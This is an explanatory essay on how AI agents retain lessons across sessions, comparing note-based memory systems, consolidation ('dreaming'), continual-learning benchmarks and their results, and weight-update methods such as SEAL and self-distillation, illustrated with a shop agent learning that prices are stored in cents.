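In the original design of *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), one call to a language model after every exchange extracted facts from the latest pair of messages, with a summary and ten earlier messages as background. For each fact, the system retrieved the ten most similar memories, and the model chose whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory the fact contradicted, or do nothing.

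In April 2026 Mem0 stopped updating and deleting stored facts, because doing so sometimes erased details that were important or turned out to matter later. The company gives the example of a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. If the system overwrites the city, it can no longer tell what "your old neighborhood" refers to. The new version makes a single call to the model and only adds facts.

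This would help the shop. If the engineers convert the table in June, the agent needs both rules, because an old export from March will still be in cents. The redesign also fixed another problem that could have lost the lesson. Mem0 found that the old system often ignored facts that came from the agent rather than the user, and the agent had worked out that the prices were in cents. But the memory store now keeps growing, as Mem0 warns developers, and it may contain two contradictory notes, so retrieval has to return the right one. In Mem0's own tests on histories of a million tokens, resolving contradictions was the system's weakest category.

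### Reworking notes between sessions

After a year, the shop's agent might have nine notes about the orders table, some of them out of date. Consolidation means merging, correcting and generalising such notes.

The villagers in *Generative Agents* do an early version of this two or three times a day. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, the program gives the model the latest 100 memories and has it write three high-level questions that those memories could answer. The program then retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions, citing the supporting memories. A character called Klaus had to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. He chose the neighbour he ran into most often when the program skipped this step, but chose Maria when it was included, because the program had stored the conclusion that both of them cared about research.

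Rewriting notes can lose details, though. If each rewrite has a 90 per cent chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten rewrites. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more sudden loss in an earlier method, in which a model rewrote all its notes after every task. The notes were 18,282 tokens long at step 60. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and the agent did worse than it had with no notes. The paper also describes a slower decay, in which prompts drift towards short, generic advice, so the cents rule might end up as "check units carefully".

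The ACE system keeps its notes as a playbook of separate bullet points. Each bullet has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. A Generator attempts a task and marks which bullets helped or misled it, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns the lessons into a few new bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, so no model rewrites all of it. A separate step removes near-duplicate bullets.

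ACE might keep the cents rule for a long time, unless that last step treated "orders are in cents" and "refunds are in dollars" as duplicates. Getting the rule into the playbook is harder. ACE can learn without being given the right answers when running the code shows whether an attempt worked, but the shop's query ran without errors and still gave the wrong result. ACE made the model slightly worse when it had to learn without the right answers on a task of labelling financial documents, where nothing like a crash signals a mistake.

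A long playbook isn't always best, either. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's routine as one of many possible routines and has an agent improve the routine itself. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

Anthropic has a process for consolidating an agent's memories outside its working sessions, which it calls dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a dream as a job that takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. Over a few minutes or hours, a model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. It writes the result to a new store and keeps the old one unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one if they don't want it. The feature is still a research preview.

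A dream can find patterns that no single session contains. If three of the shop's agents have each corrected a hundredfold error in the orders table, a dream could turn the three incidents into one rule. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the feature, mentions recurring mistakes and preferences shared across a team as typical finds.

But the model has to judge what is worth keeping, and a developer's instructions can lead it to judge badly. Anthropic's documentation gives "ignore one-off debugging notes" as a sample instruction, and the model could easily mistake a rule learned from a single wrong report for such a note. The old store would still contain the rule, but if the developer lets dreams update memory automatically, nobody may notice that the rule is gone.

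### The case for learning in text

Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) argues that text is the best place for most of what an agent learns. Letta is a company that grew out of MemGPT and makes agents with memory, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument deserves attention. It describes an agent as a pair (θ, C), the model's weights and the learned context. The agent faces a long series of tasks, and continual learning means keeping the total loss low:

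minimise Σ_t L_t(θ, C_t)

Here L_t measures how badly the agent does on task t. Researchers have traditionally tried to lower the total across tasks by changing θ. Letta would mostly leave θ alone and improve C after each task.

One advantage is that people can read C. The shop's finance manager can open the notes file, see the cents rule and correct it, but nobody could find that rule among billions of weights. Mistakes are also easy to undo by deleting a line or restoring last week's file. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores with both features and a log of which agent and session each memory came from. Text also makes it easy to keep each customer's data separate. A company that trained on its customers' sessions instead would need a separate model for each customer or risk leaking one customer's data to another.

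For Letta, the main advantage of notes is that they remain usable when the model is replaced. The shop can switch to a better model and keep the file, but it would lose anything the old model had learned in its weights. Voyager provides some support. When Wang and colleagues gave its skill library to AutoGPT, a different agent, AutoGPT completed three of four new tasks at least once, whereas it completed none without the library. Both agents ran on GPT-4, though, so this shows skills moving between harnesses. Moving them between models is harder. *Meta Context Engineering* reports that contexts written by a strong model lose some of their value when a weaker one uses them.

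The other advantages have limits too. A person who reads a note may still be unable to predict how the model will use it. A bad note is easy to undo only after someone notices the mistake, which could take a long time with an error as hard to spot as the one about cents.

### Objections

The simplest objection is that space is limited. Letta concedes this, putting contexts at 200,000 to a million tokens in late 2025, and adds that models reason less well as their contexts fill up. This doesn't seem very serious for rules. The cents note takes about 30 tokens, so a million tokens would hold more than 30,000 notes like it, and an agent rarely needs more than a few at once. Space is a much bigger problem for an agent that keeps raw transcripts. Providers can lower the cost of input by reusing their earlier processing of text that hasn't changed, which Zhang and colleagues found cut ACE's input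 bill by over 80 per cent.

Memory designers worry more about dependence on retrieval, with good reason. A person who had made the cents mistake in March would probably remember it on seeing the price column. An agent finds its note about the mistake only if its query happens to match, and nothing looks wrong at that moment to prompt a search. The agent could retrieve more notes to be safe, but *Panini*, a paper on structured memory, points out that irrelevant passages can lead a model to produce more unsupported statements.

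Some skills are also hard to write down. The cents rule is among the easiest lessons to record, because it fits in a sentence and one receipt is enough to confirm it. It is much harder to write down how an experienced analyst can tell which of two hundred totals needs a second look. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on a simulated shopping website, where the agent had to find products by varying its searches. The agent wrote a reflection after each failure, but the reflections did not help, and the researchers stopped the experiment after four attempts.

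Letta itself now accepts much of this. Its *Memory Models* (2026) reports that notes written by general-purpose models become vague after repeated refinement or stay too specific to be useful elsewhere, and often fail to change what the agent does. The paper attributes this to training, which rewards models for fixing a bug but not for working out which parts of the codebase tend to have bugs. Letta's remedy is to train a specialized model to write notes that improve later performance. The lessons would still be stored as text, but the skill of writing them would be in that model's weights.

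Finally, sceptics object that notes give the model no new abilities. Notes do leave the model itself unchanged, and they can only bring out what it could already do with the right prompt, but that may be a great deal. Letta cites models trained only on text from before 1930 that can learn from their context to program in Python, a language from 1991. It would be odd not to count that as a new ability, although short programs require few unfamiliar concepts that build on one another, so the example doesn't settle whether a model could learn linear algebra this way. The underlying model still limits what notes can achieve. Shinn and colleagues found that reflection improved GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems but did not help a small open model.

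Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who founded Engram, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they aim to give a model as much knowledge of a company as an employee has after several years. Letta expects agents to eventually use both methods, storing new lessons as text and later training some of them into the weights, where they take up no context. The cents rule would be a poor candidate for this training because the engineers could quickly make it false.

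## Whether agents with memory improve with experience

The shop's agent got the April calculation right with the cents note in its prompt, but it might have done so without the note. The model could have checked the table against a receipt, or the April question might have been easier. To find out whether an agent has learned, a researcher has to run it twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once without.

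### Gain

The difference between the two scores is the gain:

g = r(with experience) − r(without experience)

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 when it starts every task afresh and 0.55 when it can draw on earlier tasks. Its gain is 0.15. If the highest possible score is 1.0, the agent had 0.60 left to gain, so it captured a quarter of its headroom:

g / (r(max) − r(without experience)) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

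An agent that scores 0.80 in both runs is better at the tasks but has learned nothing from doing them. A score that rises over time doesn't prove learning either, because the later tasks may be easier. The gain avoids this problem because a task's difficulty affects both runs.

Dividing the gain by the headroom gives it more weight when an agent starts near the top. An agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 has gained half the headroom. But the division also magnifies the effect of luck for these agents. If an agent scores 0.98 without experience, a lucky gain of 0.01 counts as half the headroom.

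The run without experience must also prevent the agent from using information from earlier sessions. In *SCLATE* (2026), which tests agents over 346 rounds of work, one model recovered rules from earlier sessions even when it had no memory system, by calling a tool that the other models rarely used. This raises the score for the run without experience and makes the gain from experience look smaller than it is.

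### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve combinations of model and memory using this measure, a ratio that education researchers had already used to compare physics courses. The agents worked in six domains: they fixed issues in one software codebase, mapped radio transmitters, estimated patients' survival across a series of clinical studies, queried a database, played poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecast furniture sales.

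The tasks in each domain share a hidden structure that a model couldn't know from training. The researchers didn't simply combine questions from existing tests, because a strong enough model could answer those without learning anything along the way. Two or three experts reviewed each domain's tasks to check that they were realistic and that experience from early tasks would help with later ones.

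The database task is close to the shop's problem. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction it leaves unused, so an agent that runs three queries scores 0.8. The designers gave tables and columns obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified, and stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out on question 4 shouldn't have to work it out again on question 15. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it learned is now false.

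In the radio task, an agent receives 90 scans of a 168 MHz-wide band and, after each scan, reports which frequencies are in use. Transmitters can go silent for long periods, so an agent that looks only at the latest scan will miss some. In one example, a transmitter at 395 MHz appeared in two of the first six scans but not in the seventh. An agent that has learned keeps it in the report and marks it as inactive. The score is the overlap between the reported and true frequencies, divided by the total range that either covers. An agent therefore loses points for leaving out a silent transmitter or reporting one that doesn't exist.

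The simplest kind of memory was full context, which keeps the whole history of the task in the prompt. The researchers also tested a notepad that the model updates at every turn; Mem0, which retrieves extracted facts; ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons; and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarise long conversations. They ran each combination on every task five times, except the one with Codex, which they ran once.

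| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Score above GPT-5.4 without experience (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
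| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

Both percentages are averages over the six domains. The gain compares each system with itself, and the next column compares it with a fixed standard. In the bottom row, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with experience but still did worse than GPT-5.4 did with none.

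Every combination gained something on average, although no model's weights changed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that past experience doesn't shape what these agents do later. But even the best captured only about a quarter of its headroom. That result is hard to judge, because even a perfect learner would fall short of 100 per cent, since it has no experience to use on the first task of a sequence. There is also no human score for comparison yet, though Snorkel AI, which hosts the leaderboard, is working on one for some of the tasks.

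Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context outperforms systems built to manage memory. Their evidence is mixed. Full context clearly beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, and it beat ACE with GPT-5.4 at less than a third of the cost. But Mem0 and full context had nearly the same gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad beat full context with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sequences were also short, at 12 to 120 tasks, which favours a method that works only while everything fits into the context.

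Improvement also varied widely between domains. The top system improved quickly at forecasting sales and steadily at mapping transmitters, but barely improved at poker, fixing code or estimating survival. Its gain on the database task came mostly from avoiding very low scores, as its score often fell to zero without experience but stayed above a floor with it. Claude Code did better than the top system on that task, capturing 43.6 per cent of its headroom, and captured 65.1 per cent on sales.

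Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They also relied too much on the latest tasks and too little on older ones that were still relevant. In the clinical studies, spurious correlations seem to have misled every agent, and none found the structure that the experts had judged learnable.

The researchers split the gain at points where the environment changed, such as the database migration, to see whether agents were retaining old lessons or learning new ones. An agent's gain on the first task after a change measures stability, because the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions and can only use what it already knew. Its gain on later tasks measures plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable. Full context and Claude Code were the most plastic, but ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost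 no stability.

GPT-5.4's stability was weak because the model failed to make good use of the earlier transcript, which could still be in the prompt. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, but the weights stayed the same. In principle the problem is easier to repair than catastrophic forgetting, because the information still exists.

The benchmark didn't include any method that updates weights, so it can't show whether such methods would do better. In late November 2026 the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original twelve combinations, although the company's other leaderboards already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the page's figures also differ from the paper's, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between memory systems. The page lists a gain of 22.4 per cent for Mem0 and 15.6 per cent for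 GPT-5.4 with a notepad, the latter twice the paper's figure.

### Newer models take better notes

Anthropic has since tried newer models on the benchmark's database task. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the difficulty as deciding what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the experiments in detail.

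Each question started a new session, and the only thing that carried over was a directory of notes. After answering, Claude learned the correct answer and could write a note for later. To learn well from a mistake, it had to record the failure, form a hypothesis about the cause, test the hypothesis and turn the result into a rule. The models differed in how far they got:

- Sonnet 4.6 reached the hypothesis stage but left a scatter of files containing untested guesses.
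- Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after the grader's verdict and wrote corrections when it had been wrong.
- Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop. Most of its entries gave a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps it had found.

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed the loop. With memory, they scored about the same as Opus 5, but without it they scored slightly higher, so by the gain formula they learned slightly less from experience. This isn't necessarily a step backwards, since a model that can quickly work out an unfamiliar database has less need of notes about it.

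Older models struggled partly because they often didn't read their notes. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 opened its notes before answering less than half the time, whereas Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its hypotheses explicitly, its score nearly doubled, which suggests that it could use notes but didn't reliably do so unprompted.

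More detailed instructions could make memory less useful. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having a memory, probably because successes contain information too. If a query on a strangely named table returns the right answer, the agent has learned what the table holds, but under this rule it doesn't record that and has to work it out again next time.

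Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player earns badges by winning major battles. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. It kept a file for every battle, every item and every character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. At one point it began a fourth "main" memory folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

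Claude Fable 5 earned four badges in a similar number of steps, with nine files in two folders and one overview file. It recorded information the game didn't provide, such as routes, plans for coming battles and rules for using its own memory. It didn't record its money or position, which the screen shows.

This comparison doesn't measure the gain from memory, because Fable 5 is a much more capable model than Sonnet 3.7 and might have won more badges even without memory. Not all of its rules were well founded, either. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching involves chance, so one success is weak evidence for the rule, and a notes file can preserve an unfounded rule as easily as a fact.

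### Is it worth organising experience?

Turning experience into notes may not be worthwhile if an agent does as well with the full context. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating the effect of having past experience from the effect of organising it. It used 100 tasks in each of five fields, ordered from easy to hard so that later tasks could reuse skills from earlier ones. The finance tasks, for example, progressed from basic calculation through market analysis to strategic decisions. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise a "skill", a stored set of instructions.

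Three versions of the agents were tested on law, finance and healthcare tasks, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. The first started afresh on every task and scored 0.469 on average. The second kept its earlier context and feedback and scored 0.585. The third also maintained a library of skills and scored 0.582, so the library brought no improvement on average. These averages cover only the tasks on which every version produced a valid answer. Keeping the context closed about 22 per cent of the gap between the first version's score and a perfect score of 1, which is close to the best results on Continual Learning Bench.

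The results behind this average differed by type of task. The library did at least as well as plain context in all six comparisons on questions with one short correct answer, and in five of six on tasks that a program could check. On open-ended tasks, plain context did better in five of six comparisons. Guan and colleagues suggest that written skills help an agent follow a fixed procedure consistently but can make it stick too closely to its earlier solutions. Sticking to earlier solutions would be fine for calculating the shop's weekly sales total, but less so for analysing why sales fell.

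It is also unclear how much the agents learned about the subjects themselves. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 without experience and 0.857 with it. Some of this gain may come from learning, through feedback, what form of answer the grader accepts. That is real learning, but it doesn't improve medical knowledge. Experience didn't always help. On open-ended mathematics problems, Opus 4.7's score fell from 0.400 to 0.208 when it worked through the sequence with its skill library.

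GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5 differed in a similar way, which suggests that accumulating narrow notes is mainly a problem for older or less capable models. But even models that keep only a few useful notes may gain nothing from them if the original record is still available.

Kumar (2026), writing for the software vendor Hatchery, reports in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that agents get the best results on all the major memory benchmarks if they simply search their own event logs, and that the advantage grows with the model's intelligence. With strong models, dreaming added nothing over the raw logs. Searching the logs lets an agent put off compression until it has a question to answer. That would avoid the difficulty Anthropic describes, because the agent wouldn't have to guess in advance what will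 matter. However, as Asawa and colleagues point out, most tests of memory systems measure whether an agent can recall something from its history, which is easier than getting better at a job.

Anthropic's own results support consolidation in some cases. According to 机器之心, the company took about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software firm it had bought, and had Opus 5 agents build a wiki, a set of linked pages summarising them. The agents wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. Anthropic then tested Claude on 25 questions about the files. With only the wiki, Claude met 13 per cent of the grading criteria after two sessions of building and 48 per cent after 128. It met 53 per cent with only a search tool and 61 per cent with both, using about 20,000 fewer tokens per question with both than with search alone.

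The wiki did slightly worse than search when it replaced search, but adding it to search closed about 17 per cent of the gap between search alone and a perfect score. A firm would have to ask enough questions to recover the cost of 128 sessions. The agents were also studying documents that other people had written, so the experiment tested whether consolidation makes a large body of text easier to use, which is only part of learning from one's own mistakes.

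The wiki helped more when answers were scattered across files. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from several files, Claude scored 87 per cent with the wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. On another legal task, where Claude could usually find each point in a single file, the wiki had no clear benefit. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki without abstracting anything from them.

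How the wiki is built also matters. In one simulated acquisition, several agents wrote to the same table of contract terms and overwrote each other's work. A legal brief based on the result covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders wanted. Anthropic then had Claude reflect on the failure and rewrite the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, each contract got its own page, written by one agent and quoting the terms word for word, and the brief covered more of the facts. Claude improved the procedure for making notes as well as the notes, though it needed a grader's list of missing facts.

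How useful a memory design looks also depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary task sequences, which don't guarantee any overlap, with sequences built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. The tasks covered coding, research and reasoning. The sequences built for reuse distinguished good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely distinguished them.

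That weakens any conclusion from two designs with equal scores, since the better design may have had little to reuse. Guan and colleagues did order their tasks to share skills, and 69.5 per cent of the tasks that could reuse an earlier core skill did so. But earlier tasks covered only about a third of the core skills that later tasks required. A skill library might help more in a more repetitive job, such as the shop's weekly report. *AdMem* (2026) tested agents on games, web research and tool use, and likewise found that long-term memory improved their work over long periods when similar situations came up again.

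### When memory makes an agent worse

Memory usually helps at least a little. *SCLATE* tested ten models, and all ten scored higher with each kind of memory than with none. Adding a specialised memory system to the notes a harness already keeps was less reliable and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Eight of those 11 used the Hermes harness, whose own notes and skills were already good.

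The more serious danger is that an agent will trust a false note. In *Pokémon Red*, the player has to cross a mountain cave from west to east, and a nearby one-way ledge drops the player back onto the road they came from. 机器之心 describes a run in which Claude used a building as a landmark but noted that it stood east of the mountain, when it was on the west side. On leaving the building, Claude concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded this as done. Soon afterwards it fell off the ledge. It concluded that it had started on the east side and walked too far west, so it did not correct the false note.

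Anthropic then continued the game from that point in two ways. In one, Claude kept the false note. It fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to the previous town and never reached the next one. In the other, a dreaming process first compared the notes with the record of the session, found the mistake and rewrote the note. Claude then walked back through the mountain and reached the next town. This is a single example, but the cause is clear because the note was the difference between the two continuations. It also shows a benefit of consolidation that may not show up in average scores. An agent that relies on its notes and never returns to the original record may have no way to discover that a note was wrong from the start.

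Some notes are true at first and become false later, as the cents rule does when the shop's engineers convert the table to dollars. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a stream of 160 tasks in which the agent had to choose the right tool. For a while the same tool kept working, and memory helped. Then the rules reversed, and during the reversal an agent that kept every note succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for an agent with no memory.

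Replacing old notes with new ones didn't help, because the system replaced a note only after finding another tool that worked. Until then, it kept following the outdated note and choosing the wrong tool. Zhou and colleagues had more success with a system that withdraws a note once recent results contradict it often enough, for example after three recent outcomes if fewer than about a third were successes. Withdrawn notes go into an archive that people can inspect but the agent no longer retrieves from. Withdrawing notes this way raised the success rate during the reversal to 95 per cent, and most of the remaining errors came in the first few tasks, before enough contrary evidence had built up.

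The archive would also let the shop retire the cents rule in June and still recover it for an old export, which avoids the drawback that led Mem0 to stop deleting facts.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η the probability that it follows the note, and b the benefit of its notes that are still correct. An agent is better off with no memory when

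ξη > b

Suppose the shop's agent retrieves the old cents rule for half of its reports after June and follows it 80 per cent of the time. The rule then causes errors in 40 per cent of those reports. If the agent's other notes prevent errors in only 25 per cent of reports, deleting the whole file would improve its work.

A fixed program rather than a language model made the choices in the simulation, so the result shows how much outdated notes can harm an agent that follows them, but not how often a real agent would follow them. A better model could lower η by noticing when a note conflicts with current data. Notes that record the evidence for each rule, as Opus 5's do, should make such conflicts easier to notice. But the false note in *Pokémon* shows that a language model can also explain the conflict away.

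A memory system can also avoid harming an agent without improving its performance. In a simulation of changing user preferences, an agent that kept every note succeeded 14 per cent of the time during the reversal, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without memory. The best version of Zhou and colleagues' system avoided this collapse, but over the whole stream it did no better than the agent without memory.

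A correct note can also hurt performance when the agent applies it to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds in which several families of task kept recurring. When an agent used one shared memory for all the families, instructions learned from one could interfere with its work on another. Across 27 sequences with Qwen3-Coder-Next, keeping a separate memory for each family raised average performance by 0.063 over shared memory and by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory. These figures imply that updating a shared memory was slightly worse on average than never updating it.

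In another comparison, Cheng and colleagues kept the proposed skills and the decisions about which to accept the same, and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This raised the average from 0.713 to 0.816. The agent had already learned useful skills, and much of the loss came from applying them to the wrong tasks. For the shop, this would mean retrieving the cents rule for questions about orders but not for questions about refunds. The method depends on identifying which family a new task belongs to, which is easy when the two tables have different names and harder when a question involves both.

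## Learning by changing the weights after release

The shop's engineers could instead train the cents rule into the model, so that the agent would apply it without looking up a note. They would have to use one corrected report to change billions of weights that the model's other abilities also depend on.

### From a corrected report to a weight update

The engineers would start by choosing training examples, because most of a day's log records routine work and some of the corrections in it are mistaken or apply to a single case. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) represents each logged interaction as a user's task, the model's response and the user's next message. That message may support several changes that apply under different conditions, or no lasting change. For example, the finance manager's complaint supports dividing values in the orders table by 100, but not dividing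 those in the refunds table or reporting lower sales in general.

They also have to work out which of the agent's actions caused the result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. The March session might have taken 40 steps, with the error in only one. A training method that gives the whole session one low score makes all 40 steps less likely, including the sensible ones. Over thousands of sessions this effect averages out, because sensible steps also occur in successful sessions, but one user's day contains far fewer sessions.

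Then there is the damage to other abilities. Suppose a training step of size η reduces the loss on example a. To a first approximation, the loss on some other task b changes by

ΔL_b ≈ −η ∇L_a · ∇L_b

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. If the product is negative, learning a makes b worse. In the two-weight model that forgot task A, the gradients are (−1, −1) for A and (3, 0) for B once training on B has brought w₁ down to 0.5. Their product is −3, so the next step on B raises the loss on A by about 3η. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses interactions like these to analyse both which experience is worth learning from and which old behaviour an update disrupts. The interactions also change as training continues, so an example that does no harm in March may do some in June.

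The engineers have to test the new weights before anyone uses them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a suitable test for facts. It trains a model on 20 facts one at a time and, after each, checks whether the model can still use all the earlier ones. It compares this model with the original model given the relevant fact in its prompt.

### Why firms don't update a model for each user

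Testing is probably the biggest obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification", rather than computing time, as the main drawback of continual learning in deployment. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, a safety review by people who deliberately attack it, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which apply to one particular set of weights. A firm that retrained a separate copy for each of a million users every night would have a million unchecked models.

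Separate copies are also expensive to run, because a provider saves money by serving many users at once from the same weights. LoRA reduces this cost by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA can train two thin matrices with 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8 per cent as many. A provider could store one addition per user, but it would still have to test each one.

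Pooling everyone's data in one model avoids this, but it risks leaking data between customers and exposes the model to attack. Harrington and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that people could feed false or harmful material to a model that absorbs new information quickly.

*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way around the certification problem for compressed models, in which each 4-bit code stands for a small range of values. Its training method moves the weights only within those ranges, so the released file stays the same. But the certification tests measured the model's behaviour, and any update that teaches the model something must change its behaviour.

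### Models that write their own lessons

Training a model on a text teaches it few of the facts in the text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on passages from a reading test and then asked it questions without showing it the passages. Training raised its accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. When they also trained it on implications it had written out for each passage, its accuracy reached 39.7 per cent.

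Their method, SEAL, trains the model to write more useful material. Given a passage C, the model writes a "self-edit" SE, and an inner loop trains a copy of the model on it:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a given text more probable. The updated copy of the model then answers questions about the passage. An outer loop rewards self-edits that improve the answers and trains the model to write more like them. For the reading test, the loop rewarded only the best of several candidate self-edits for each passage.

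After two rounds with 50 passages each, accuracy reached 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent the model achieved with study material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. When the model had to absorb 200 passages in one training run, it scored 43.8 per cent with SEAL and 39.4 per cent with the GPT-4.1 material.

Zweiger and colleagues also let a model with one billion weights choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. The share of these self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20 per cent without the outer loop to 72.5 per cent with it. But the test used only eight puzzles, chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings, and settings designed by people solved all eight.

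SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. Evaluating each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because computing each reward required training and testing a model. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers, and the finance manager's email doesn't come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the text is still in its context.

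Sutton and Javed would object to the whole approach, since they call synthetic data "a big mistake" in their interview with Sequoia Capital. Their company, Oak Lab, is based on the premise that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations from experience. Their objection applies less to SEAL than to training on invented data, because SEAL's self-edits restate and extend a real text from outside the model, which supplies the new information.

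### A teacher that has seen the answer

In-context learning can also provide the training signal for a weight update. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only a task x, while the teacher also sees c, an expert's worked answer to that task. The student writes a response y, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimising

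L(θ) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c) ]

where the average is over responses the student writes.

Suppose the student is writing the shop's sales query and gives a probability of 0.1 to dividing by 100. The teacher, which has the corrected query in its context, gives it 0.9. The log of their ratio is about 2.2, so there is a strong push towards dividing. Where both give the next token a probability of 0.8, the log is 0 and there is nothing to correct. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the worked answer makes a difference. This also helps with credit assignment, because each token gets its own signal. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from a variant of this formula that averages over the teacher's probabilities.)

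The method, SDFT, works only if the teacher is good. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the base model solved 42 per cent of the tasks, while the teacher, which is the same model given the worked answers, solved all of them. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the base model's usual behaviour. It scored 0.68 on a measure of how far its probabilities had moved from the base model's, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the worked answers by ordinary fine-tuning.

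To test learning of new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. They asked the model both direct questions about the disasters and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Fully correct on direct questions (%) | Correct on indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
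| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| The right article in the prompt, no training | 91 | 100 |

SDFT clearly beat the other training methods, but putting the article in the prompt worked slightly better. The comparison favours the prompt because the researchers always supplied the right article, which a real agent would have to find.

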